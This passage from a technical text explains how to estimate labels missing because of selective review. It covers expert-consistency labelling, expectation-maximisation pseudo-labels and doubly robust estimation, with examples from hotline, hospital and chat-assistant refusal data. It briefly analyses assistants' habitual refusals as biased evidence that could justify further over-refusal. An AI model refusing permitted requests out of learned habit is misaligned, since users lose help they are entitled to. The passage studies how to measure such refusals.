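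The method was tested on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The label, which exists only for investigated calls, is whether authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. On the real data, the added labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the workers' decisions not to investigate were seldom predictable enough to meet the 5% limit.

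The method did much better on partly simulated data, but the researchers had defined every call in that data with a predicted chance of investigation of 90% or less as one that the workers correctly declined. This guaranteed that expert agreement was right. The experiment does show that testing only on investigated calls can hide a model's failures, since the model trained without the added labels looked adequate on those calls and failed only when the test included the others.

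Usually only one expert decides each case, so what looks like agreement among experts may be one person's habit. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) estimate how a prediction of the experts' decision would change if one expert's past cases counted slightly more. They use the experts' decision as the label only if the prediction is confident and does not depend on one or a few experts. Otherwise, they use the observed outcome.

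Twenty simulated experts chose which emergency patients should get priority. A patient's outcome was visible only if an expert had selected them. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who needs priority above one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Simulated experts | Observed outcomes only | Experts' decisions only | Combined labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
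| Guess about one kind of patient, accurate about the rest | 0.782 | 0.544 | 0.846 |
| Half of them reject every woman | 0.776 | 0.669 | 0.801 |
| All of them reject 80% of women who need priority | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.796 |
| One sees 95% of the women and rejects them all | 0.776 | 0.615 | 0.787 |
| All of them reject every woman | 0.695 | 0.544 | 0.594 |

The combined labels helped in every case except the last. If the experts reject 80% of the women, their decisions are too inconsistent for the method to copy. If they all reject every woman, their decisions pass every test of agreement, and the method adds their prejudice to the training data as fact. The researchers suggest checking whether the new labels greatly change how often the model selects each group. In a version without missing outcomes, the gap between women's and men's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points in the failed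 case and by 10 to 21 points in the other biased cases. A large shift is only a warning sign, because the groups' needs may really differ.

The improvements in the table are weaker evidence about missing labels than they appear. The observed outcome was admission to hospital, but the experts also considered age and pain, which were also reasons for priority in the simulation. With every outcome visible, the combined labels still raised the first row's AUC from 0.796 to 0.858, almost the same gain as before. Most of the benefit therefore came from the experts' better judgement of who needed priority.

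The 2021 study also tested combined labels on 46,544 calls to the hotline. Models trained on these labels were better at finding cases where investigators confirmed the report or offered the family services, and they still predicted placements well. But De-Arteaga and colleagues could measure this only on investigated calls, so they couldn't use the real data to check the labels for the other calls.

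This method suits decisions by human moderators better than an assistant's own refusals. An assistant that refuses the same request 200 times resembles one expert with a fixed habit, and several assistants trained on similar refusals resemble a group of experts with a shared bias. Treating their agreement as proof of harm would use past refusals to justify new ones. Agreement among independent pharmacists that a dosage question is safe would be much better evidence.

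### Pseudo-labels from a model of the decision

Chang and Wiens designed the expectation-maximisation method from the lending simulation for medical records in which doctors test some groups more than others. It has four steps:

1. Train a disease model on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, *t̂*, from their features and group. Keep this model fixed.
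3. Give each tested patient their real label. Give each untested patient a pseudo-label *Q* equal to the disease model's current prediction.
4. Retrain the disease model on all patients, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

Step 4 finds the predictions *ŷ* that minimise

ℒ(*Q*, *ŷ*) + *Q* · ℒ(*ỹ*, *ŷt̂*),

where ℒ is the usual logarithmic loss and *ỹ* is the recorded label, which is zero for everyone untested. The first term keeps predictions close to the pseudo-labels. The second compares the record with *ŷt̂*, the chance that a patient is both ill and tested.

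For an untested patient with a pseudo-label of 40%, the best prediction in the next step is 39% if *t̂* is 0.1, about 35% if it is 0.5, and 30% if it is 0.9. The method therefore lowers its estimates most for untested people whom doctors would usually test. Estimates fall less for a group that doctors seldom test, which counteracts the raw records' tendency to make that group look healthy.

If *t̂* is zero, the second term has no effect and the model learns its own prediction again. In Hardt's terms, this is a loop with α = 0 and *b* = 1. Expectation-maximisation therefore can't correct a firm refusal or a kind of conversation that the monitor never flags. Worst-case training at least makes the model less confident about such cases.

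The method also assumes that, among people with the same features, the group affects who gets a test but not who is ill. In chat data, the reviewers' workload could serve as the group if it affects which conversations they read but is unrelated to harm. A user's past flags would be a poor choice because they may predict harm as well as review.

In the main simulation, doctors tested 25% of patients and tested one group twice as often as the other, although its disease rate was half as high. Across repeated runs with different relationships between features and disease, the median AUC was 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy, 0.787 for expectation-maximisation and 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients. The model trained only on tested patients was usually more accurate than expectation-maximisation, but its worst AUC was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for expectation-maximisation.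 Expectation-maximisation also had a smaller gap in accuracy between the groups. When testing was rare, no method reduced that gap well.

They then used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis. About 90% had received the relevant test, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them using simulated testing rules. Expectation-maximisation reached a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on every label and 0.593 for the next-best method. Some other methods had smaller gaps between Black and white patients. The results are encouraging, but the task was hard even with every label, and the simulated rules may be simpler than doctors' decisions.

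AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it does not show whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. A tested patient who is ill adds to both terms of the loss, so positive cases count twice. If doctors tested everyone in a group with a disease rate of 20%, the prediction that minimizes the loss would be 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. A developer would have to recalibrate such a model before using it in a guard that blocks everything above a fixed risk.

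### Correcting predictions with logged decisions

If the old assistant sometimes answered the kind of request it usually refused, the log contains real labels that can correct a model's guesses. The *doubly robust* estimator from the lending simulation adds weighted prediction errors to the predicted labels *m*(*X*):

estimated number harmful = Σ *m*(*X*) + Σ (*Y* − *m*(*X*))/*e*(*X*),

where the first sum covers all requests and the second only the answered ones.

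In the earlier weighting example, the assistant answers a random quarter of the 200 "poison" requests, and 10 of the 50 answers are harmful. If a model wrongly predicts a 30% chance of harm for every request, its predicted total is 60 harmful answers. On the 50 answered requests it predicts 15, five too many. Multiplying that error by four and subtracting it from the predicted total gives 60 − 20 = 40, the true number of harmful answers.

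The estimate is called doubly robust because it remains correct if either the propensity or the model's prediction is wrong, but not both. If the developer wrongly records the propensity as 0.5 but the model correctly predicts 20%, the errors on the answered requests add up to zero and the estimate is again 40. Inverse-propensity weighting alone would give 20. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 30% and a recorded propensity of 0.5, the doubly robust estimate is 60 − 10 = 50 instead of 40. The protection also fails if unrecorded factors determined which requests the assistant answered.

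The estimate becomes unstable when the propensity is very small. Suppose the assistant answers only 1% of these requests and happens to answer two. Even if the model correctly predicts 20% and the propensity is exact, each prediction error is multiplied by 100. The estimate averages 40 across the possible logs, but in any single log it is 0 if neither answer is harmful, 100 if one is, and 200 if both are.

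The typical error over all possible logs is about 10 requests at a propensity of 25% and about 56 at 1%. Better predictions reduce it, because the weights multiply only the model's errors. If the model gave the harmful requests a probability of 80% and the harmless ones 5%, the typical error at 1% would fall from 56 to about 14. The developer might instead cap the weights at 20, but if the model predicted 30% for every request, the average estimate would then be 56, which would still contain most of the model's original error.

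Chang and Wiens explain that the variance of such estimates is roughly inversely proportional to the smallest propensity. When the propensity is zero, as it is above a guard's fixed threshold, no error can be observed and the estimate is only the model's guess.

Developers can also use logged decisions to estimate how a different rule would have performed. They weight each logged result by the probability that the new rule would make that decision, divided by the probability that the old rule would. Suppose a useful answer scores 1, a harmful one −3, and a refusal 0. The 50 answers above score 40 − 30 = 10 in total, or 0.05 per request. For a rule that answers three-quarters of these requests, each logged answer counts 0.75/0.25 = 3 times, so the estimated score is 0.15 per request. The new rule is better here, but it would be worse if one harmful answer outweighed more than four useful ones.

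This works only if the old system records its probabilities when it makes each decision. It is also much easier to apply to the choice between answering and refusing than to whole replies. If a new model makes each word of a 100-word reply 5% more probable, that reply's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. Treating all answers as one decision avoids such large weights, but assumes that the new model's answers would be about as useful and as harmful as the old one's.

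Choosing the best of many rules creates another risk. If 20% of answers to some type of request are harmful and the log contains only two answers to that type, there is a 64% chance that both are harmless. A developer who searches for the rule with the highest estimated value will tend to select one that answers types of request whose logged answers happened to be harmless. The developer therefore needs a fresh sample to check the chosen rule.

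| Method | What the developer must log | Main assumptions | Missing label it recovers | Use on language-model safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private generation or replay | The request and earlier conversation | The generated answer resembles the one users would get; the grader is accurate on it | A verdict on the answer, but not its effect on the user | Yes. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, though not to measure over-refusal |
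| Shadow deployment | The guard's verdict, the delivered answer and the user's reaction | No other guard hides the answer; users will behave similarly once blocking starts | Whether a case the new guard would block is harmful | Yes. Anthropic measured the flag rate on live Claude traffic, which is not a measure of accuracy |
| Expert consistency | Features, experts' identities and decisions, and any outcomes | Agreement reflects knowledge, not shared bias | The likely label where experts almost always make the same decision | De-Arteaga and colleagues tested it on hotline and emergency-department data |
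| Expectation-maximisation | Features, who received a review or test, and the results | Features suffice to predict the label; review is possible for every kind of case | A probability for each unreviewed case | Chang and Wiens tested it on simulated and hospital data |
| Doubly robust estimation and learning from logged decisions | Features, decisions, their probabilities and observed results | Labels are missing at random; propensities are not close to zero; predictions or propensities are correct | An average rate of harm, or the value of a new rule | The lending simulation described earlier tested a doubly robust method on credit data |
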